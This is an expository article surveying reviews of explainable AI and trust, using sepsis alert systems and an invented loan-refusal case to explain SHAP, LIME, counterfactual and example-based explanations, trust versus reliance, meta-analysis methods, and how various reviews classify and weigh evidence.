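# Reviews of Trust in Explainable AI: What They Cover and Where They Disagree

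## Explainable AI, trust and how reviews weigh evidence

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods that show people why an AI system produced an output, or how the system works in general. The field grew quickly from about 2015, when machine learning had produced highly accurate systems that nobody, including their developers, could easily understand. Many researchers expected explanations to make people trust such systems. Others have since tested that expectation in experiments, and reviewers have drawn conflicting conclusions from the results.

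Hospital alarms for sepsis are a useful example. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, put the number of patients at 48.9 million a year worldwide. Sepsis can kill within hours, but the standard laboratory test, a blood culture, takes at least eight hours. Some hospitals therefore run the Epic Sepsis Module, a prediction program inside their electronic patient records. It computes a risk score from a patient's vital signs and test results and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold.

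A doctor needs several things in order to act on a sepsis alert, and an explanation of that alert is only one of them. Zhang and colleagues interviewed six clinicians who had used the Epic module. The clinicians wanted earlier warnings, fewer false alarms, reasons for the score and some indication of what to do next. The module did list how much each factor contributed to the score, but so deep in the interface that only one of the six knew about it. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who worked with another sepsis system, TREWS. Those clinicians talked about watching the system over many patients, colleagues' recommendations, and evidence that it had worked on patients like their own.

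### Black boxes and interpretable models

A black-box model turns inputs into an output in a way that its users cannot trace. The usual example is a deep neural network, which might pass a patient's measurements through many layers of arithmetic, with no single step that a doctor would recognise as a reason. Developers can leave such a model unchanged and apply a separate procedure after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. Or they can build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to follow its reasoning directly. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) calls interpretable models "glass-box", while *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) calls the same approach "intrinsic".

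Lemaire, Mellouli and Jaquet (2026), in *Temporal Sepsis Modeling*, built an interpretable model for sepsis. They boiled down the hourly records of 3,940 intensive-care patients to 98 features that a doctor can read, such as the lowest carbon dioxide level in the patient's breath during the hours when blood calcium was above a certain value. A simple classifier then combines the features:

P(sepsis | patient) ∝ P(sepsis) × ∏ P(feature j | sepsis)^w_j

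The calculation starts from the share of patients who have sepsis and multiplies it, feature by feature, by how common this patient's reading is among septic patients. It does the same for patients without sepsis and compares the two products. The weight w_j, between 0 and 1, shrinks the influence of less useful features. Interpretability is a matter of degree here, because every factor can be inspected but a busy doctor may not be able to follow 98 of them. Lemaire and colleagues themselves use a feature-attribution technique to pick out the few that mattered most for a given patient.

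Making a model explainable need not reduce its accuracy much, at least on data of this kind. The model scored 0.983 and the best-known black-box competitors scored 0.985, on a scale where 1 means always ranking a septic patient above a non-septic one and 0.5 means doing no better than chance. But the patients all came from one database, and Lemaire and colleagues kept only those with complete records, so performance on an ordinary ward could be lower.

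Post-hoc explanations can be wrong about the model because a separate procedure produces them. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did. An explanation of why the alert fired may seem plausible to any doctor but still be unfaithful, and the doctor has no easy way to tell.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as a patient's high score. A global explanation describes the model's general behaviour, such as which measurements weigh most across all patients. The doctor deciding about antibiotics in the next ten minutes mostly needs a local explanation, while the committee deciding whether the hospital should install the system mostly needs a global one.

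### Three types of explanation

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs. The most popular method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the model's average output, φ₀, and gives each of the patient's features a contribution φ_i, so that

output = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

SHAP calculates a feature's contribution by comparing the model's output with and without that feature, across all combinations of the other features. In an invented example with two features, the average risk is 10%. Knowing only the patient's lactate (a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen) would raise the prediction to 40%, knowing only the heart rate would raise it to 20%, and knowing both would raise it to 70%. Lactate adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 40. Heart rate adds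 10 or 30, which averages to 20. The average risk and the two contributions add up to the prediction (10 + 40 + 20 = 70). Averaging the sizes of such contributions over many patients turns the local explanations into a global one. For the models in *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, heart rate, blood pressure and lactate are among the largest contributors.

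LIME, another widely used attribution method, alters the input and measures how the prediction changes. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) applied it to a model that uses intensive-care admission notes to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. LIME removed words from the note, and the display coloured those that pushed the prediction towards death or survival.

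Attributions describe a model's behaviour. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* cautions that they do not establish that a feature causes sepsis. A large contribution from lactate to a model's prediction is no reason to think that lowering lactate would treat the patient.

Counterfactual explanations describe a small change to the input that would have flipped the prediction. Lemaire and colleagues work through two patients. The first had a predicted sepsis risk of 44%, just under the 50% threshold, and reducing the variation in exhaled carbon dioxide was enough to raise it to 87%. The second had a predicted risk of 99.98%, and it took six successive changes to bring it below 50%. These included lowering the patient's minimum temperature from 37.6 to 31.3 °C, making the blood more acidic, and raising the oxygen supply to slightly above 100%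 oxygen. A patient that cold would be in danger, and the oxygen level is impossible, yet the model's estimate of sepsis risk falls. Lemaire and colleagues allowed every variable to change for this demonstration, and they advise users to restrict the list with a clinician's help. Without that restriction, a counterfactual shows where the model's decision boundary is, but may not correspond to anything a doctor could or should do.

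Example-based explanations point to similar cases. For each patient, Hou and Wang's system retrieved the three most similar patients in the training data whose outcome matched the prediction, and highlighted the medical terms that the notes had in common. A doctor shown a predicted death would therefore see three similar patients who died and none of the similar patients who went home, which makes the explanation look like stronger evidence than it is.

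Past patients can also be part of the prediction itself. The sepsis model in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) finds a patient's nearest neighbours in past records and uses them to estimate the risk of death under each of twelve treatment plans. A deep neural network determines which patients count as near, so a doctor could in principle inspect the neighbours and still not know why they were selected. Systems like this are hard to categorise, and two reviewers could classify the same one differently. Haag lists example-based explanations as global, whereas Hou and Wang treat patient retrieval as an explanation of a single prediction.

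### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most research on trust in AI takes its definitions from two older works, neither of them about modern AI. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people in organisations as someone's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" when they expect that party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) adapts the idea to machines, defining trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable.

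The definitions differ slightly, because willingness is closer to action than expectation is. To compare studies, it is enough to combine them and define trust as a person's attitude of willingness to depend on a system when something is at risk.

Both definitions include risk or vulnerability because a doctor with nothing to lose can go along with the alert without trusting it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) explains that, on Mayer and colleagues' account, people can cooperate without trust when nobody is vulnerable, and that the right word is confidence when there is no risk. The sepsis doctor is vulnerable. Her patient gets needless treatment if she follows a false alert and may die if she overrides a correct one, and she answers for the decision in either case. A volunteer who rates a made-up sepsis tool in an online survey runs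 no such risk, so the rating may not measure trust in the sense of either definition.

A system's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify trusting it. Mayer and colleagues named ability, benevolence and integrity as three such properties in people. Visser and colleagues report that these are commonly adapted for machines by replacing ability with performance, and benevolence and integrity with the system's process and purpose. Trust does not always match trustworthiness. A doctor may distrust an excellent alert because the last system was a nuisance, or trust a poor one because the screen looks professional.

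Reliance is whether a person follows the advice, adjusts to it or overrides it. Lee and See stress that it is often a matter of degree, and the sepsis case supports this. Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the possible treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and drugs that raise blood pressure along the other. They recorded whether a physician chose a plan the AI had mentioned, a plan one step away from it, or something else. Researchers typically measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching behaviour, and the two can differ, as when a doctor follows an alert she distrusts because hospital policy requires it.

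The goal that many researchers now set is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance. Rejecting its help when it would have been useful is what Lee and See call disuse. The figures that Henry and colleagues give for TREWS make the difficulty concrete. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases, but clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated. A doctor who treated every flagged patient for sepsis would be wrong more often than right, and a doctor who ignored every alert would throw away a system that catches four cases in five. More trust across the board would not help either of them. They need some way to tell the good alerts from the bad. (Visser and colleagues add that distrust may be a separate attitude from trust, and a useful one.)

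### Where the expected link came from

The idea that a machine should explain itself is older than machine learning. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, early AI systems reasoned by logical steps and could print a trace of them, which served as a basis for explanation but did not satisfy users. Machine learning models did not provide even this trace. When Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016, they argued that faithful and intelligible explanations could get people to trust machine learning and use it well. As Visser and colleagues point out, Ribeiro and his co-authors also used LIME to expose a model that had learned a false connection. In that case, the explanation was a reason to withhold trust.

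DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a large explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. Its stated aim was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Eleven teams developed explainable systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha described how the programme expected explanations to help. The user receives a recommendation with an explanation, which improves the user's mental model, or picture of how the system works and where it fails. With a better mental model, the user performs the task better and can judge when to trust or doubt the system. Gunning's 2017 programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed "When do you fail?" next to "When can I trust you?" among the questions a user might ask an AI system.

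DARPA wanted users to trust AI "appropriately", so an explanation that led a user to reject a bad recommendation would have been a success. Much of the later research was less careful, and Visser and colleagues find many studies that assume explanations will increase trust.

The programme's wording also leaves a tension in the idea unresolved. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance on a machine when it is too complex to understand fully in practice. If that is right, trust is partly a substitute for understanding. A doctor who could check every step behind the sepsis alert would have less need to trust it, so a very good explanation might improve her decisions without changing her trust.

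### How reviews weigh evidence

Each experiment on whether explanations build trust tests a particular explanation on particular people, so no single experiment can settle the question. Reviewers combine the results of several experiments, and their answer can depend on how they combine them.

A systematic review finds and selects studies by a stated, repeatable procedure. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, searched three databases for publications on explainability and trust, found 1,305, and kept 90 after applying their published criteria. Readers can therefore rerun the search or dispute the criteria. A scoping review also searches systematically, but its purpose is to map what researchers have studied, which methods they used, and where the gaps are. It often includes no rating of study quality and usually no estimate of an effect, so it is a weak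 basis for saying whether explanations work.

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Studies use different scales, so the analyst first converts each result into an effect size, a common measure of how strong a relationship is or how far apart two groups are. One effect size is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Another is the standardised difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average within each group. If doctors who see explanations rate their trust in a sepsis alert at 5.0 out of 7 on average, doctors who see none rate it at 4.5, and the standard deviation in each group is about 1 point, the standardised difference is about (5.0 − 4.5) / 1 = 0.5.

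That figure comes from a sample, and another sample would give a different one. Analysts show this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range usually calculated so that 95% of the intervals from repeated studies would contain the true value. With 50 doctors in each group, the interval around 0.5 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and with 500 it narrows to about 0.37 to 0.63. A meta-analysis gives more weight to the more precise studies.

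Pooling makes most sense when the studies estimate roughly the same thing. Heterogeneity is variation between their results beyond what chance would produce. If explanations raised trust by 0.8 among medical students and lowered it by 0.4 among senior intensive-care physicians, an average of 0.2 would describe neither group. Analysts often report heterogeneity as I², the percentage of the variation that chance does not account for. When I² is high, the average is less informative and the reasons the studies differ matter more.

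Pooling studies does not correct their flaws, so reviewers rate each study's risk of bias, which is how far its design or reporting could have distorted its result. They check, for example, whether doctors were randomly assigned to see explanations, whether many participants dropped out, and whether the researchers reported every outcome they measured or only the favorable ones.

Many reviews of XAI cover studies too varied to pool, so they use vote counting, which tallies how many studies found an increase in trust, no effect or a decrease. This method is easy to understand but can badly mislead. Suppose explanations raise trust by 0.3 standard deviations, and ten experiments test this with 30 doctors per group. On average, about eight of the ten will fail to reach statistical significance because the groups are too small to reliably detect an effect of that size. A vote count would then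 favor "no effect" by eight to two. A meta-analysis of the same experiments would typically give an estimate near 0.3, with a confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.46, which excludes zero.

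## What the reviews cover and how they classify it

How much a review can teach readers about trust depends on what the reviewers were looking for. Some of the most cited reviews of explainable AI catalogue algorithms and contain no evidence about users. Other reviewers collected experiments in which people saw explanations. Still others looked for everything that might affect a doctor's trust in a machine, and explanation is a small part of that.

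### Five families of review

The first reviews were technical surveys of methods. In *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, Adadi and Berrada (2018) gave four reasons for wanting an explanation: to justify a decision, to control the system, to improve it, and to discover something new. In *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti and colleagues (2019) sorted methods by the problem they solve, such as explaining a whole model or explaining a single output. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI*, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020) defined a system as explainable only relative to the people who have to understand it. All three surveys present trust as something explanations should produce, but they review algorithms and do not test whether they do.

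Reviews of trustworthy AI in general treat explainability as one principle among several. Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, and Li and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, put it alongside fairness, privacy and accountability. A system can have one of these properties without the others, as when a bank's system could explain every loan refusal clearly and still discriminate.

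Reviews of user studies are the main source of evidence on whether explanations change what people think and do. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, analysed 97 papers. Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, analysed 107 experiments. Haque and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a User Perspective*, used 58 articles to work out what end users need from explanations. Some of these reviews concentrate on the user interface, as Chromik and Butz did in *Human-XAI Interaction* (2021). Others concentrate on theory, such as Herz and Klesel's *Theorizing Explanations* (2026), which examined 44 studies with human participants to see which theories the researchers had used.

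These reviewers often justify their work by pointing to a gap that someone else had already partly filled. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) states that a comprehensive synthesis of user studies is still lacking, three years after Rong and colleagues published one. It is more justified in criticizing reviewers for concentrating on AI and neglecting older software that also gives reasons, such as search engines and phishing warnings.

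Medicine has many reviews of its own, and they vary in scope. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) covers only the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers anything that influences that trust. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) covers patients as well as clinicians, and includes 40 studies selected from 872 records.

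Finally, some papers review other reviews. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2023) builds its taxonomy from earlier surveys of methods. *Explainability in Generative AI* (Kumarage and Saarela, 2025) summarises nine reviews on explaining systems that produce text, images or other content. A preprint on the "trust gap" in clinical AI covers 130 medical reviews, listed in *Supplementary Information for Trust Gap in Clinical Artificial Intelligence*.

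The families overlap, and a few important reviews differ from the rest mainly in method. Atf and Lewis meta-analyzed how strongly explainability and trust are correlated. Haag pooled experiments with 4,589 participants to assess whether explanations improve people's decisions. Visser and colleagues surveyed how researchers measure trust and argued that the aim should be appropriate reliance.

The table gives the scope of the main reviews. Human–computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computers, and information systems (IS) is the study of how organisations use them.

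| Review | Year | Studies | Years searched | Fields | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromik and Butz | 2021 | 91 | to 2020 | HCI | How should an interface present explanations? |
| Langer and colleagues | 2021 | over 100 | to 2021 | Various | Who wants explanations, and what do they require? |
| Rong and colleagues | 2022 | 97 | latest five years | HCI and AI | How do researchers test explanations on people, and with what effects? |
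| Haque and colleagues | 2023 | 58 | to 2022 | Various | What do end users need, and how do explanations affect them? |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | 2023 | 70 | 2010–2021 | Various | What properties do explanation methods have? |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | 2024 | 10 | to March 2023 | Medicine | How do explanations affect clinicians' trust? |
| Tun and colleagues | 2025 | 27 | 2020–November 2024 | Medicine | What influences health workers' trust in AI decision support? |
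| Kumarage and Saarela | 2025 | 9 reviews | 2020–November 2024 | Generative AI | Which techniques exist, and what are their limits? |
| Reinhard and colleagues | 2026 | 107 | 2000–May 2025 | HCI and IS | How do explanations affect perceptions, behaviour and outcomes? |
| *Supplementary Information for Trust Gap in Clinical Artificial Intelligence* | 2026 | 130 reviews | 2023–2024 | Medicine | What do reviews of clinical AI reveal about a trust gap? |

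The stakeholder taxonomy described below comes from Langer and colleagues' review, *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence?* Adding up the third column would not give a meaningful total. Several reviewers searched the same conferences over overlapping years, so a single well-known experiment may appear in three or four of the samples.

### Technical properties

Reviewers also disagree about how to classify an explanation. An invented example makes the differences easier to see. A bank's model scores loan applications from 0 to 1, and the bank refuses any below 0.50. An applicant who wants €10,000 gets 0.38. The software displays a bar chart that starts from an average score of 0.55 and shows that existing debt took off 0.15, a short time in the current job took off 0.05, and a steady income added 0.03.

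A technical taxonomy classifies this chart by how the software produced it. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical one. It first separates local from global explanations, then divides them by kind of data. Tables, text and images are the most common kinds, but there are also methods for sound, time series and networks. It then divides them by type of explanation, with nine named classes and a tenth for everything else.

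These classes include feature attributions, counterfactuals, examples and simple models that imitate complex ones. For instance, an analyst can train a decision tree to reproduce the bank model's outputs, then read the tree as a set of if-then rules. A saliency mask highlights the pixels or words that contributed most to an output. Neuron-activation methods search for inputs that strongly activate one part of a neural network, which suggests what that part detects.

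A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output changes with one feature. For the bank's model and a debt of v, the calculation is

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other features of applicant i)

The analyst takes n past applicants, sets everyone's debt to v, leaves their other details unchanged, runs the model f on all of them and averages the scores. Repeating this for different values of v gives a curve. The curve might be flat even if extra debt lowered the scores of employees and raised those of business owners, because averaging can hide such differences. A related method, individual conditional expectation, draws a separate line for each applicant and would show both effects.

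In this scheme, the bank's chart is a local, post-hoc explanation of a model for tabular data. It belongs to two classes, Shapley values (which SHAP calculates) and feature importance, because Cappuccio and colleagues list these separately but describe Shapley values as a type of feature importance.

The scheme doesn't account for who reads an explanation or how it is presented. The chart has the same label whether a data scientist or the applicant is looking at it, and whether or not they understand it. If a second bank calculated identical contributions but put them in a sentence ("We refused your application mainly because of your existing debt"), its explanation would still be in the same class as the chart. Cappuccio and colleagues account for presentation by treating it as a separate stage from generating the explanation, a distinction they trace to DARPA. Experiments often examine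 presentation, which Reinhard and colleagues recorded as a factor in 49 of the 107 they reviewed.

### The user's question

Reinhard and colleagues instead classify an explanation by the question it answers. They take a list of questions that users ask about AI and match "why?" to factual reasoning, "what else?" to analogy, "why not?" to contrast, and "how could I get a different result?" to counterfactual reasoning. They add questions about the model as a whole, about changed inputs and about the system's certainty. The answers below are for the refused loan, and the last column shows how many of their 107 experiments tested each kind of explanation. One experiment could test several kinds.

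| Question | Possible answer | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model refuse? | Your existing debt lowered the score most. | 74 |
| What else is like this case? | These three applicants had similar finances, and the model refused them too. | 23 |
| How certain is the model? | It puts the chance that this refusal is correct at 80%. | 17 |
| How does the model decide in general? | It weighs debt against income, then looks at time in the job. | 16 |
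| How could I get a different result? | With €4,000 less debt, you would have qualified. | 14 |
| Why not the result I expected? | You expected the small-loan rate, but the model offers it only to existing customers. | 11 |
| What if I changed the request? | For €8,000 the score would be 0.45, still a refusal. | 3 |

Researchers have tested explanations that answer "why?" about five times as often as explanations that tell an applicant how to qualify next time, though the applicant would probably find the second kind more useful. So a reviewer's conclusion that explanations do or don't raise trust mostly applies to the first kind.

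The boundaries are not always clear. When a system can only approve or refuse, "why did you refuse?" and "why didn't you approve?" are almost the same question, and the contrast matters only when there are more options. A statement of certainty is also hard to classify. It may help someone decide whether to follow the advice, but as Reinhard and colleagues point out, it gives no insight into the system's reasoning.

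This taxonomy leaves out the method used to produce an explanation, so it has no check on whether the explanation is faithful to the model's calculation. A SHAP chart, a set of highlighted keywords and a paragraph of fluent text can all answer "why?". The paragraph would count as a "why" explanation even if it named a reason that played no part in the calculation, and an applicant might well prefer it to the chart.

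### Stakeholders and influences on trust

Langer and colleagues start with the people who want explanations and sort them into five classes. In the loan example, these are users (the loan officer), developers (the engineers), deployers (the bank), regulators (the financial regulator), and the people a decision affects (the applicant). The officer wants to know whether to override this refusal, the engineers want to know whether the model has picked up a false pattern, and the bank wants to be able to defend its decisions. The bar chart would be of some use to all three, but nearly useless to a regulator looking for discrimination, which becomes visible only across many applications.

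People in the same stakeholder class can differ as much as people in different classes. A trainee and an officer with twenty years' experience are both users, but may need quite different explanations. Reinhard and colleagues cite experiments in which expertise mattered. Wang and Yin (2021) argued that people need to know the subject to understand the explanations, and Lee and Chew (2023) found that laypeople tended to over-rely on AI advice. One person can also be in two classes. If the applicant applies through a phone app and no officer is involved, she is both the user and the person the decision affects.

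The distinction between those two roles matters for trust. The loan officer can follow the model or override it, so her reliance is observable. The applicant may consider the decision fair or decide to complain, but she has no advice to follow, so reliance in that sense does not apply to her. Reinhard and colleagues included only experiments with end users, and findings about people who use advice may not apply to people affected by the resulting decisions.

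Reviews that start from trust instead of explanation usually list influences on trust, which can be sorted into the person, the system and the context. *Influences on User Trust in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence* (Jermutus, Kneale and colleagues, 2022) is organised around what influences trust. Explainability is one of eight themes in the review by Tun and colleagues. According to the health-technology news site HTN, their recommendations include interpretable algorithms (the system), hands-on training (the person) and clearer legal responsibility (the context).

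For the applicant, the personal influences might include an earlier refusal by another bank's software and her knowledge of credit scoring. The system's influences include its accuracy and the bar chart. The context includes how badly she needs the money and whether she can appeal to a human. This taxonomy usefully shows how small a part an explanation may play. If she needs the money for next month's rent and has no right of appeal, a better bar chart may do little to increase her trust in the bank.

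But a list of influences does not show how they combine or whether the resulting trust is deserved. The bank could win more trust by writing a friendlier letter, without changing the model. Researchers also pay uneven attention to the three groups. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a narrative review of work from 1995 to June 2025, criticizes many studies for not fully reporting risk, time pressure and accountability, which are all part of the context. Of the 107 experiments that Reinhard and colleagues reviewed, 19 considered participants' expertise in the subject, nine considered the complexity of the task, and only two considered how much the decision mattered.

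### From explanation to outcome

None of these taxonomies shows how an explanation might lead to trust, or how trust might lead to a better decision. The two largest reviews of user studies both partly address this by classifying what researchers measure.

Rong and colleagues searched five years of papers from nine leading conferences, including CHI in human–computer interaction and NeurIPS in machine learning. They looked for papers that combined a term such as "explainable AI" with a term such as "user study", and kept the 97 that used an explanation technique and tested it on people. They grouped these papers by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability, or the performance of people and AI working together. A paper could be in more than one group, and 31 measured trust.

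Rong and colleagues found that explanations made people feel they understood the model better, but had mixed effects when researchers tested that understanding, for example by asking participants to predict the model's next output. About half of the relevant papers confirmed an increase in trust, and the other half did not. Rong and colleagues also examined what the 97 papers cited, and found many references to algorithms such as SHAP but surprisingly few to research on human cognition.

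Rong and colleagues describe trust as a mixture of confidence in a model's accuracy, comfort with using it, and willingness to let it decide. The studies in their trust group measured it with questionnaires or by observing how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement is closer to reliance than to trust, so the group mixes the two, which makes the summary on trust harder to interpret.

Reinhard and colleagues distinguish the two, at least in principle. At the end of May 2025, they searched 20 leading journals and conferences in human–computer interaction and information systems and got 853 hits. Screening titles and abstracts reduced these to 155, and reading the full papers reduced them to 74. Following citations backwards and forwards added 33, for a total of 107. The earliest experiment, by Mao and Benbasat in 2001, tested explanations in a knowledge-based system. Few followed until 2018,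 when the number rose sharply.

To organise the results, they borrowed a model from psychology with four stages: stimulus, organism, response and consequence. For the loan officer in the invented case, the stimulus is the explanation, here the bar chart with its particular content and format. The organism stage is what happens in her mind. She judges whether the chart is clear and contains enough information, whether she understands and trusts the whole system, and how much effort it takes. Her response is to follow or override the refusal, spot or miss an error, and want or not want to use the system again. The consequences are the quality of the decision, the time it took, and how much she engaged with the system or learned from it. Her expertise and the difficulty of the case can strengthen or weaken the effect at any stage.

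Reinhard and colleagues usefully divide the organism stage into the *explanans* (what does the explaining) and the *explanandum* (what needs explaining), two terms from philosophy. The officer can find the chart very clear and think less of the model because of what it shows. A questionnaire that measured only her satisfaction would not separate the two judgements.

Their coding also shows which parts of the chain researchers have studied. Researchers measured trust most often, in 51 of the 107 experiments, followed by people's acceptance of the AI's advice in 37 and task performance in 35. Only seven tested whether people could recognise the AI's errors. Most of the research was done online, and many experimenters used mock-ups or written scenarios instead of a working AI system.

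Reinhard and colleagues conclude that explanations are meant to increase trust and often do, citing experiments by Silva and colleagues (2023) and others. In an experiment by Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), explanations raised trust indirectly, to the extent that people found the justification good and the system transparent. Westphal and colleagues (2023) were among the few who found no effect, while Zhang and colleagues (2021) and Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) found that explanations could lower trust. Reinhard and colleagues write that when the system's accuracy was low or medium, explanations had no effect on people's willingness to trust it or even reduced that willingness.

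"Harm" is a debatable word for that last result. If the bank's model is wrong a third of the time and the chart helps the officer notice, her trust should fall. The chart would be harmful only if it also made her less willing to follow the model's correct advice, and a trust score can't show whether it did.

The conclusion that explanations often raise trust is also imprecise. Reinhard and colleagues analysed the papers qualitatively, so they do not estimate the size of the effect, and they describe how the results divide only as "many" and "a few". They judged quality by the reputation of the journals and conferences and did not report a risk-of-bias rating for each experiment. Their broad category of trust includes credibility, accountability and reliability, and their detailed list of codes also puts overreliance and appropriate reliance under trust, even though acceptance of advice is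 listed as a separate response. This may partly explain why they sound more positive than Rong and colleagues, though the two samples also cover different years and venues.

Reading the four stages as a causal chain raises a deeper problem. Suppose researchers randomly give half of a group of loan officers the bar chart, and find that those officers trust the model more and follow it more often. Random assignment supports the claim that the chart caused both changes, but it does not establish that trusting the model more made officers follow it more often, because the researchers did not randomly assign trust. The chart might have increased compliance by making refusals easier to justify to a manager, even if trust played no part. To test whether trust affects compliance, researchers would have to change trust by some other means, or make strong assumptions about what else differs between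 trusting and distrustful officers. Reinhard and colleagues describe their framework as causal, but acknowledge in their limitations that they do not mean to imply direct causation between parts of an explanation and users' results.

The framework still helps locate disagreements. Reinhard and colleagues report that explanations generally made systems easier to understand, but that better understanding did not always increase trust. They also cite work in which explanations improved overall performance but made people worse at spotting errors. Someone worried about a rare, serious mistake might not call that a success, even though performance improved.

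No type of explanation is best at every stage. In Lee and Chew's experiment, counterfactuals reduced overreliance among both experts and laypeople, but Herm (2023) found that they took more mental effort than examples did. Tsai and colleagues (2021) found that examples worked better than lists of features, but Binns and colleagues (2018) found that explanations based on similar cases made decisions seem less fair when people saw them next to other types. A bank choosing whether to explain a decision with a bar chart or with three similar applicants would first have to decide whether workload, fairness or overreliance mattered most.

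### Reviews of reviews

There are now so many reviews that some researchers have started to review them. A tertiary review from 2024 covers 29 systematic reviews and surveys of explainable AI from 2019 to May 2023, which together analysed more than two thousand papers. It identifies only five of the 29 as directly relevant to practitioners. Its most important finding for trust is that the reviewers often did not assess the quality of the studies they included, so a weak experiment could count for as much as a strong one. It also lists the effect of explanations on users as still an open problem.

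Kumarage and Saarela searched six databases in November 2024 for reviews on explaining generative AI. They found 145 records and kept nine reviews, eight of them from 2024. Four of the nine dealt with healthcare. The reviews mostly discussed methods designed for older systems, including SHAP and saliency maps, and Kumarage and Saarela conclude that these methods work poorly on generative AI. SHAP divides a single number among the inputs. A chatbot outputs a whole passage of text, so it is unclear which number to divide, and the same prompt can produce a different passage the next time. They also found no standard way to evaluate explanations of generative AI, which makes it difficult to compare techniques.

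Their search required both "generative AI" and "explainable AI", or close variants of them. It would have missed a review that used the terms "large language models" and "interpretability" instead, as much of the work on explaining chatbots does.

The preprint on clinical AI has the largest sample of the three, but *Supplementary Information for Trust Gap in Clinical Artificial Intelligence* gives several reasons to put little weight on it. The authors report 88,615 records from four databases, but the final set came only from PubMed, filtered for free full texts and systematic reviews. They included 130 of the 131 records that remained. The filter excluded any review behind a paywall, however relevant.

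Going by their titles, only about eight of the 130 concern explainability or trust. One of these covers using LIME and SHAP to detect Alzheimer's disease, and another covers the reasons for requiring explainability in medical decision support. Most of the other 120 or so are about how well AI performs a medical task, and a few have little to do with AI, such as a review of ways to reduce the radiation dose in head scans. One entry is a correction notice for a review that is also on the list, so the same work is counted twice.

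The preprint also classifies the reviews poorly. The authors assigned every review to clinical specialties and AI techniques, but many of the assignments do not match the titles. A review of corneal diseases is listed under emergency and critical care, and one on dental anomalies is under drug discovery. According to their checklist, the authors rated the reviews with AMSTAR-2, a standard tool for judging the quality of systematic reviews, but a high rating would not make a review of scan doses informative about trust. The figure of 130 greatly overstates how much evidence on trust the preprint contains.

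## The kinds of evidence the reviews rely on

To find out whether an explanation works, researchers can use questionnaires to ask people about their trust, watch what people do with the AI's advice, interview or observe them at work, or calculate a technical score without involving users. Only questionnaires and interviews address trust as an attitude. Behaviour is evidence of reliance, while technical scores assess the explanation itself. A reviewer who reports "mixed effects on trust" may be combining several of these kinds of evidence.

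### Questionnaires

Most of the evidence on trust comes from questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use them. Participants typically use or watch a system, then rate how much they agree with each statement in a list. The examples below are from a scale that *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) recommends for this field. The wording is from *Features of Explainability* (2022), where the system was an app.

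| Statement | Subject |
|---|---|
| "I am confident in the app. I feel that it works well." | Confidence |
| "I am wary of the app." | Distrust (researchers reverse the score) |
| "The outputs of the app are very predictable." | Consistency |
| "The app is efficient in that it works very quickly." | Speed |
| "The app can perform the task better than a novice human user." | Ability |

Averaging questionnaire answers into one trust score mixes people's willingness to depend on a system with their beliefs about its qualities. A doctor could find a sepsis alert fast and predictable but not want to depend on it, and its speed would still raise her trust score.

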